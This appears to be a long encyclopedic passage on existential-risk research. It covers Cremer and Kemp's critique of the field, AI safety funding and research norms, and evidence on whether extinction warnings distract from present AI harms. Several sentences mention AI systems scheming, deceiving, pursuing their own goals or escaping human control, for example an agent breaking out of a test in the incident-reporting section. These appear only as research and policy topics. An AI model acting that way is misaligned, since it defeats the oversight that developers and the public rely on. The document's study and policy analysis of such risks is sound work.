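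Assemblies can only advise unless governments agree to be bound by them. Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the recommendations of France's climate assembly of 150 citizens "without filter", but he immediately rejected three of the 149 proposals, and his government weakened many others, including the one on ecocide. In 2021 organisers used a lottery to choose 100 people from around the world for a global assembly on the climate. This assembly came closer than any national body to representing humanity, but no government had to act on the declaration its members presented at the UN climate summit in Glasgow.

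## Effects on research

Cremer and Kemp want citizens to judge proposals for reducing existential risk partly because they distrust the methods of the field that produces those proposals. When people call a subject the most important in the world, it attracts money and recruits. But they may also become reluctant to criticise it, because anything that slows the work seems to put everyone in danger.

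### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp call the field's original outlook the "techno-utopian approach". They find it in Bostrom's papers and, in a more moderate form, in Ord's *The Precipice*. They describe it as combining transhumanism with two moral views. Total utilitarians want as much well-being in the universe as possible, so they count every extra happy life as a gain. Strong longtermists think an action's effects on the distant future often matter more than its effects now. Someone who accepts all three will think the main loss in extinction is an enormous future population of enhanced or digital minds.

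Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes these values because it covers any permanent failure to reach technological maturity. If humanity lived for a billion years in fair and sustainable societies but never made another major technological advance, that would be an existential catastrophe by his definition, just like a nuclear war that killed everyone. Bostrom need not think the two equally bad, but both are failures under maxipok.

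Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people share this outlook. In one survey they cite, 23.6 per cent of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90 per cent of respondents were men. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular moral theory may still be true, but they argue that a field should not rely on one contested theory to choose which dangers to study on everyone's behalf.

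Ord defines existential risk only in terms of the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He suggests that humanity first make itself safe and then take a long time to work out what future it wants. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to humanity's potential without first deciding what that potential is. They admit that this problem matters little for extinction, which nearly everyone wants to avoid. It matters more for an outcome like a permanent halt to technological progress, which a transhumanist would see as a disaster and others might see as protection.

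Cremer and Kemp criticise the best-known work on existential risk for mostly listing hazards and asking whether each could kill everyone. Disaster researchers and climate scientists usually also study people's exposure to a hazard, their vulnerability and their response. A volcanic eruption too small to make the list could still be catastrophic if it cut off vital infrastructure and the failures spread. Testing whether each hazard could kill everyone has also led some researchers to dismiss climate change as an existential risk without asking how much it raises the chance of extinction by making other disasters more likely or harder to survive. Cremer and Kemp think this test favours treating AI as an existential risk because there is little evidence to contradict a story in which it kills everyone. They warn that a field that looks for a single deadly hazard "will end up writing science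 fiction".

This criticism does not apply to the whole field. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' 2020 model of three defence layers covers response and resilience as well as prevention, and other researchers had proposed a classification based on vulnerability and exposure in 2018. But that 2018 paper had only 24 citations by May 2021, compared with 1,046 for Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers combined. Older papers have had more time to collect citations, though the gap suggests that Bostrom's approach had more influence.

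Cremer and Kemp also object that the approach treats new technology as almost unstoppable. Ord considers AI the largest existential risk, yet he recommends research to make it safe rather than a ban or a delay. Cremer and Kemp's counterexample is a 1976 treaty against using weather modification in war. The United States had tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and the treaty seems to have curbed further research. But weather control was never expected to be nearly as profitable as AI, so the treaty is weak evidence that a ban on advanced AI would hold.

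Cremer and Kemp's main proposal is that researchers separate questions of fact from questions of value. Scientists can study how likely a pathogen is to kill everyone without settling how bad extinction would be or what kind of society is worth having. Cremer and Kemp also want researchers to state their assumptions openly, borrow methods from disaster research, recruit people with more varied backgrounds and beliefs, and submit their recommendations to citizens. They argue that diverse groups make better judgements, citing a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page. But that result assumes members can recognise a better answer when one of them finds it, which is rarely possible when estimating the probability of extinction. A more varied group might still notice assumptions that like-minded people miss.

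### Pressure before publication

When the first version of their paper appeared in 2021, Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so they were criticising their own field. In a later post, they say they showed drafts to more than 20 reviewers, about half of them chosen as likely sceptics, and released version 28. They say they lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. Some reviewers, often senior scholars, tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending Open Philanthropy and other funders. Cremer and Kemp did not know whether that fear was justified.

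Several grantmakers replied publicly. One offered to fund criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. Another promised that the paper would not count against its authors or their institutions. A third wrote that whoever had issued the warnings "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". Beard and Hobson later included the paper in their anthology, so nobody succeeded in suppressing it. But people can decide not to write a criticism because they fear a funder who would never have punished them, and nobody can count how often this has happened.

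One reader thought the hostile reception had more to do with the paper's quality. The reader wrote that it took on too many subjects and often asserted a conclusion with a citation or two instead of arguing for it. Cremer and Kemp had remarked that a long future without industry need not be abhorrent, and the same reader objected that nearly half of children might die in such a future. The reader also argued that if wrong arguments could cause harm, funders had a responsibility to "reduce their reach". Others in the discussion rejected this as dangerous. The exchange shows how a belief in very high stakes can make restricting debate seem reasonable.

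Another reply was that Cremer and Kemp had misdescribed the people in the field. One researcher with five or six years' experience said they had never felt drawn to transhumanism or strong longtermism, and saw extinction as the extreme case of the risks that hospitals and health departments manage. Beard and Torres likewise found that newer recruits care less about the ethics of the far future. Critics therefore can't assume that a researcher holds Bostrom's values, though this evidence doesn't refute claims about the field's most influential texts.

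A grantmaker argued that other moral views lead to similar decisions. Someone might want eight billion ordinary people to go on living on Earth for 100,000 years, but give future people only 1 per cent of the weight of present ones. If people live for 80 years, that future contains about 10 trillion lives, which count for as much as 100 billion present lives, more than twelve times today's population. This person can give extinction great weight without assuming digital minds or space settlement. But the calculation assumes that humanity would otherwise last 100,000 years. If the risk of extinction stays at 20 per cent per century, as in Thorstad's example, the expected future is only four centuries, or 40 billion lives, which count for as much as 400 million present lives, a twentieth of today's population. The two outlooks therefore lead to similar decisions only if the risk is temporary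 or much lower than 20 per cent per century.

### How many people and how few funders

About 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organisations in September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 did technical research, and the rest worked on policy, advocacy and similar tasks. The count misses many university researchers whose departments do not call themselves safety organisations. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) suggests that the people who focus on safety within AI companies might all fit on one transatlantic flight.

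Published research has grown faster. At three leading machine-learning conferences, AI safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026. (A language model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts, so the boundary is rough.)

Total spending on biosecurity is a poor guide to how much work goes into preventing extinction. The United States spends an estimated $27 billion on biodefence in 2026, up from $17 billion in 2019, according to 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*. Yet by one estimate from August 2025, fewer than 100 people in the world worked full-time on preventing the worst biological catastrophes.

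Nongovernmental work on nuclear risk depends heavily on donations, and its largest donor has left. The MacArthur Foundation supplied nearly 60 per cent of the philanthropic money in 2021, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nuclear weapons are an ever present danger*. That year it announced that it would end its funding in 2023, as Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* reports. By another count, its departure cut philanthropic funding for this work from about $50 million a year to $30 million.

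AI safety has much more money, but most of it comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The table uses estimates from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion (all catastrophic risks) |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
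| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Five smaller funders | $7 million | $78 million |

Coefficient Giving provided about 70 per cent of the 2025 total. Its share could fall to roughly half in 2026, but the new money is less independent than the number of funders suggests. Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, and the OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, whose products safety researchers need to criticise.

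### How urgency may bend research

A dominant funder can decide which questions a field studies. Coefficient Giving usually finds projects through its own research instead of waiting for applications, so its staff's views affect which ideas are considered. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, recalls strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. Lewars advises wealthy donors and runs a fund, so he could gain if donors spread their money more widely.

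MacArthur's withdrawal is firmer evidence. In 2015 its board set the goal of ending production of weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminating stockpiles by 2025. The foundation left the field after deciding that there was no longer a "line of sight" to that goal, although it saw significant evidence that its grantees were having an effect elsewhere in nuclear policy, according to *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* by the Arms Control Association, itself a grantee. The board's choice of goal therefore determined whether dozens of organisations kept their largest source of funding.

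The conference papers suggest that funders have less control over AI safety as a whole. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a known link to a specialist safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954, about 16 per cent, in 2026. The 2026 figure is a minimum because some links are hard to trace, but most of the growth has come from researchers outside the specialist field. Open Philanthropy is still by far the most acknowledged specialist funder, with 120 papers since 2019, while the next had ten. Funders also disagree with one another. Jaan Tallinn, the founding donor of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants speed limits, veto committees and off-switches for AI, the kind of restriction that Cremer and Kemp accused the field of neglecting.

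Having more funders also raises the risk that a harmful project gets funded. If ten funders decide independently, and each has a 5 per cent chance of mistakenly approving such a project, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will fund it. Lewars acknowledges this risk but thinks a handful of large funders who share their assessments would avoid most of it, whereas a single funder has no peer to point out its mistakes.

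Secrecy about hazards can make research harder to check. Few people would want a journal to print instructions for making a virus that could kill everyone, but a researcher can also call a result dangerous and so protect weak work from scrutiny. Cremer and Kemp urge effective altruists to stop classifying so much information as hazardous. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim, and that only one met the standard for openness.

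Ten papers are too few for a firm conclusion, and the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28 per cent. Navaie also judged the papers without a second reviewer. Secrecy may not be the cause of the lack of checks, because replication is also uncommon in mainstream AI research, where it earns little credit. Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations seriously, so those researchers admitted doubt despite their sense of urgency.

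Alarming results may also spread more widely than reassuring ones. Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe this century includes unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia, but journalists have repeatedly reported it as the chance of extinction. Cremer and Kemp add that a number sounds scientific even when it rests on one person's judgement. Still, one misreported estimate does not establish a general pattern. The most frightening subjects also do not dominate the conference papers. Of 2,328 safety papers since 2019, 657 were about interpretability and only 34 about scheming and deception by AI systems. The public may hear about a different mix of results. A fairer test would compare how often newspapers quoted the specialists' estimate of extinction from AI in the 2022 forecasting tournament with how often they quoted the superforecasters' much lower one.

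### The weaknesses of a small specialism

Advocates can answer that there would be hardly any research to distort if nobody had claimed the subject was so important. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom counted academic papers to support his earlier complaint about the dung fly, and found far fewer on human extinction than on dung beetles. The comparison exaggerates the neglect, since a paper on nuclear winter or vaccines may help to prevent extinction without mentioning it, but it shows how few scholars were studying the subject directly. That has changed at least in AI, where two conferences accepted 999 safety papers in 2026.

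A small field can also lose a large part of its expertise through one administrative decision. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024 after nineteen years, even though it had donors. Cremer and Kemp report that it had received money from Elon Musk and more than $14 million from Open Philanthropy. By the institute's own account, Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring and raising funds in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

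By September 2025, 68 active organisations were doing technical AI safety research, so that subject could survive the loss of one institute. Fewer institutions support the general study of existential risk. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave 86 per cent of its money to AI and 7 per cent to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. A field that relies on such donors may grow while giving less attention to how different dangers interact, which Cremer and Kemp wanted it to study.

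### Wider agendas and stricter norms

Some critics want to change the field's methods as well as its membership. *Anti-Apocalyptic Methods for Apocalypse Studies*, an essay from CAPAS, a Heidelberg University centre that studies ideas of apocalypse, agrees with Bostrom that existential risks need urgent study. But it objects that his approach favours spectacular disasters with technological remedies and is callous about genocides, which he classes as catastrophes that humanity can survive. The essay calls for methods based on consent, dialogue and collaboration with people who already live under threat. These methods could help researchers decide what to protect and whom to consult. But they would not show how likely an engineered pandemic is, so they can only supplement the scientific methods that Cremer and Kemp recommend.

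The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to set a shared agenda. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of American and Chinese AI companies, government institutes and universities. The 2025 version covered assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. The 2026 version adds societal resilience, because growing misuse and malfunctions showed that prevention alone was not enough. It recommends research on faster repair of software flaws, screening of DNA orders, shared reporting of incidents, and tests for systems that try to escape human control.

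This agenda partly provides the broader risk assessment that Cremer and Kemp wanted, since it covers how well societies cope when a safeguard fails. It also brings together rivals who seldom agree on regulation. Bengio and colleagues think research on managing risks often benefits every country with little competitive disadvantage. But experts wrote the agenda, and no citizens' assembly approved it. A list of priorities also won't change what researchers do unless someone pays for the work. Bengio and colleagues say that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that companies need stronger incentives to use them.

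Navaie proposes norms for the quality of evidence. Researchers would register their hypotheses in advance, publish failed results, disclose funding and label speculation as speculation. For any major safety claim, they would commission at least one independent team to try to break the result. Anyone who withheld dangerous material would have to list what was missing and why, give reviewers some form of access to it and say when they would reconsider. Navaie claims that these rules would make it easier for outsiders to check the argument that an AI system is safe, but not that following them would prove it safe.

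Researchers who adopt such rules alone will publish more slowly than their competitors, so the rules are unlikely to spread unless funders, journals or conferences require them. The concentration of money that worries Cremer and Kemp could help, because a few large funders could make independent checks a condition of their grants. One of them, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, has taken a similar step by announcing a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting independently supervised inspections between leading AI companies, aimed at security failures before a model's release.

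## Whether warnings of extinction draw attention from present harms

Some critics object to the priority claim because they think warnings of extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased medical advice, fraud and mass surveillance. The objection spread in 2023, after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement. That June, the journal *Nature* ran an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* later answered the editorial.

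### What the critics claim

The fullest popular argument that warnings of extinction draw attention from present harms is *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a Noema magazine essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. They argue that governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many risks, and funders have to choose. Public attention is limited too, and people tend to look where others are looking. They conclude that making extinction from AI a global priority "necessarily" takes attention and money from problems such as job losses, privacy, biased decisions and the use of AI by authoritarian governments, and may also take them from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

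Richards and colleagues think some research on extinction is useful now, such as work on detecting manipulation by AI systems, and they do not want the research to stop. They also concede that talk of rogue AI may interest policymakers in safety. But they object to ranking extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, largely because they consider it extremely unlikely. They compare it to an asteroid strike, which societies spend little to prevent because they have more pressing problems. However, asteroid defence also shows that a priority can cost too little to crowd out much else.

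In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue that the headline-grabbing nature of extinction diverts attention from the aim of a "just transition", in which long-disadvantaged groups share in the benefits as societies come to depend on AI. They cite a preliminary study in which OpenAI's GPT-4 recommended different diagnoses and treatments depending on a patient's race or gender. They also worry about people who are missing from the data. In Mozambique, where about 90 per cent of people had no internet access, the average household produced no digital data, while an American household could produce a data point every six seconds.

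Jecker and colleagues add that the heads of AI companies have a conflict of interest when they lead public debate about AI ethics. Like Richards and colleagues, they would still consider extinction, and they call for a "wide-angle lens" that takes it seriously alongside other dangers.

Neither work measures the diversion it describes. The objection combines four claims, about public concern, media coverage, money and lawmakers' time, and any of them could be true without the others. Each is true only if present harms get less than they would have got without the warnings, and a smaller share doesn't prove that. Suppose an agency has 100 people working on present harms from AI. If alarm about extinction leads the government to hire 50 more, and 40 of the 150 work on extinction risk, present harms still gain 10 people, though their share of the staff falls to 73 per cent. If the government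 hires nobody and moves 40 people to extinction risk, only 60 are left for present harms.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) discuss the objection that warnings of extinction increase hype and investment, let technology executives dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, help companies steer discussion towards the future, and lead politicians to write laws for systems that do not exist yet. They doubt most of these links. For example, they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the alarm and the boom in generative AI investment, which rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. They also doubt that any of these effects must reduce attention to present harms, though they accept that there may be some trade-offs. Many of their replies rest on single examples, and Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute,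 which campaigns on extinction risk.

### What people worry about after reading the warnings

Public concern is the easiest of the four to test, because researchers can show people warnings and ask what they think. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments of this kind, conducted with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first and third recruited Americans, and the second recruited equal numbers of Americans and Britons.

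Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed average ratings compared with reading nothing.

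| What participants rated | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Reading about extinction made people more worried about it but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harms. In the first experiment, it made them somewhat more worried about immediate harms. Only that result and the two in the top row stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they tested. In every group in the third experiment, people thought immediate harms were much more likely than existential ones.

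The fall of 0.42 in the second experiment is the best evidence for distraction, and it only just missed significance after the adjustment. A real fall would mean that people take bias and job losses less seriously after reading about extinction. But the larger third experiment found a slight rise, and its published figures imply that any true fall is unlikely to exceed about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale.

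These experiments measured the effect of reading a few headlines once, and months of alarming news might have a different effect. Participants also gave most of their ratings separately, so they could raise one without lowering another. Someone might worry more about everything to do with AI and still write their only letter to a senator about extinction. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), concludes that the results count against a simple version of the objection, in which warnings distract individuals, but leave open how warnings affect funding and regulation.

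Warnings of extinction may not hold the public's attention for long. CFG's *From catastrophic to concrete* argues that they have failed to produce a lasting public movement, and that concern grows when people hear about nearer harms such as job losses. This fits the polls in which most Americans favour keeping AI under control but almost none name technology as the country's main problem.

### News coverage and grants

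A large sample of articles can help test whether extinction has come to dominate news about AI. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to sort 12,385 English-language articles that reported harms or dangers from AI, published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Among the American articles, 37 per cent covered social, economic and environmental harm, 31 per cent covered deliberate misuse such as fraud and cyberattacks, and 20 per cent covered discrimination and toxic content.

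Another 20 per cent covered the failures and limits of AI systems. Stories about systems escaping human control made up only part of this category, which also included ordinary unreliability and a lack of transparency. Within it, right-leaning outlets wrote more about extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning outlets wrote more about systems that do not work properly.

Extinction did not dominate this coverage. But Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 17.5 per cent of the articles they had identified, partly because many were behind paywalls. They also report totals for the whole period, which cannot show whether stories about discrimination became rarer when extinction was in the news in the spring of 2023.

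Google searches, a rough measure of public attention, were more common for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" after that spring than in the months before, but less common for autonomous weapons. ChatGPT had recently made people more curious about AI, which could have hidden any attention that present harms lost to extinction warnings. In a statistical model meant to separate the two influences, interest in extinction mostly had no clear effect on interest in present harms. It was linked to fewer searches for copyright and more for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. This is weak evidence because the model could not account for other events that affected both kinds of search.

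Grants from the same period also count against the objection. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. That month it also gave $1.1 million over two years to the Distributed AI Research Institute, which also studies present harms and had received $1 million over three years in 2021. In November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying when they would spend it.

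These figures show that funding for work on present harms continued in 2023, but they cover only a few recipients and a few months. Foundations often take longer than that to change their plans. AI safety has since received much more money, but this reduced funding for work on present harms only if some of the new money would otherwise have gone there. Many of the donors set out to reduce catastrophic risks and might never have paid for work on biased hiring software. To find out, researchers would have to track grants for both kinds of work over several years and check what new donors had funded before.

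### What lawmakers work on

At the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risks dealt with subjects related to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee later warned that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international summits naturally concentrate on global dangers, much as climate summits spend more time on warming than on local air pollution.

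Legislatures are better evidence because they deal with both extinction risks and present harms. Lawmakers in American states introduced fewer than 200 bills on AI in 2023, more than 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. The time they give to AI can therefore grow, although the added time may have come from other subjects, such as schools or roads.

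Most of these bills have little to do with extinction. The Free State Foundation (2026) found that by March 2026 state lawmakers had introduced 188 bills on deepfakes that year. They also introduced close to 100 on chatbots, at least a dozen of which became law, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Only three states, California, New York and Illinois, had passed laws aimed at catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. He objected partly that the vetoed bill concentrated on the largest models and overlooked dangers from smaller ones, a concern much like the critics'.

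*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal laws, bills, orders and other documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026. The table shows how many mentioned some of the 24 risks the study looked for, and how many set out detailed measures against those risks.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
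|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Fraud and manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 |

Privacy and fraud get more attention in the documents than any danger usually linked to extinction, and discrimination appears more than twice as often as AI pursuing its own goals. Critics can reply that dangerous capabilities appear more often than discrimination, and that inequality hardly appears. But the counts cannot explain why some risks appear more often than others. Older laws already forbid discrimination in hiring and lending, and Hung and colleagues included only documents specifically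 about AI. They also counted bills that never passed, and used a language model to classify the documents.

Some neglected problems can be both present harms and existential risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three AI risks that worried them most for the years to 2030. Concentration of power came second, chosen by 23.5 per cent, but only 3 per cent of the federal documents mention it. It harms people today if a few companies control the tools everyone needs, and it could be an existential catastrophe if it led to a permanent dictatorship.

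Narayanan, who prefers to treat AI as a normal technology, once accepted the distraction argument but said in 2025 that he had been wrong. He now thought that campaigners on present harms and on extinction often helped each other politically, though they were unwilling to work together. One of his examples was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangers from the most advanced models.

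Warnings of extinction have plainly not removed present harms from the legislative agenda, but it is harder to tell whether legislatures would have done more about those harms without the warnings. Bills and documents vary greatly in the work they require, and a single law on advanced models might occupy a committee for months. Researchers could compare the hours committees spent on each subject before and after the spring of 2023.

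### Priorities in Africa

Most of this evidence comes from rich countries, where most of the leading AI companies are based. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, studied what African governments say about AI. They read 35 speeches, press releases and other statements issued between 2023 and 2026 by ten countries and the African Union. They also read national strategies or policy frameworks from thirteen countries and one from the Union.

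All the strategies strongly emphasize economic development, but their attention to safety varies much more. Iluobe and Selvan rated it high in the strategies of Nigeria and Morocco, and low in six others, including those of Egypt and Senegal. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, expressed a common attitude when he said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI."

Where governments did discuss safety, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs, which Iluobe and Selvan call "proximate" risks. They paid very little attention to "structural" risks, such as the concentration of power and advanced systems whose goals conflict with human welfare. In these documents, the hope of growth seems more likely than warnings of extinction to draw attention from present harms.

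Iluobe and Selvan accept that poor countries have urgent needs in health and education, but they want governments to pay more attention to both kinds of risk. Other countries are setting the rules for advanced AI, and only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. Tests designed elsewhere may work badly in places with different languages and weaker infrastructure. Their sample is small, and because they rated the documents by reading them, another reader might score some countries differently. They thank attendees at an effective altruism conference for ideas, so their interest in long-term risks may partly reflect that movement's priorities.

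The study complicates the appeal to fairness by Jecker and colleagues, who want to listen to people whom AI might leave behind, because governments do not always speak for those people. A minister may want more data centres while a worker fears losing a job and a voter wants protection from faked recordings like those that inflamed ethnic tensions in Kenya's 2022 election. Researchers in rich countries who name extinction as the priority for everyone may not speak for everyone either.

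### When the two causes compete

Work to prevent extinction competes with work on present harms when both need the same people, money or legal powers but a measure for one does nothing for the other. For example, removing biased and abusive text from training data may make a model fairer without making it any less likely to escape human control.

Sometimes a measure against one danger makes another worse. Richards and colleagues give the example of limits on publishing AI models, which might keep a dangerous system from people who would misuse it. The limits would also make it harder for outsiders to examine models for bias, and could protect large companies from competition. Whether a government should adopt such a measure depends partly on how likely it thinks the catastrophe it is meant to prevent is.

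In other cases the causes support each other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms from AI can make other existential risks worse. Jecker and colleagues make a similar point about misinformation, which can help a disease spread. A society that has learned to limit false medical claims in ordinary times will be better prepared for an engineered pandemic.

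Incident reporting can help reduce both present harms and the risk of extinction. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 AI incidents, uses one classification for discrimination, leaked personal data, fraud, dangerous capabilities and harm caused by several AI agents acting together. A public office could use a similar system. A hospital might report that a model gives worse advice to some groups of patients, and a laboratory might report that an agent has broken out of a test. The same staff could investigate both, warn other users and check whether the developer had skipped a test that would have revealed the problem.

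Public databases of AI incidents rely heavily on news reports, so they miss failures that journalists never hear about. A bill introduced in Illinois in 2026 would require AI developers to report safety incidents. How much such a law helps to reduce present harms or prevent extinction depends on what counts as an incident. If companies have to report only events that could kill many people, the office receiving the reports won't learn about harm to individual hospital patients. But its staff may overlook an AI agent that escaped its developer's control if they also receive a report of every chatbot mistake.
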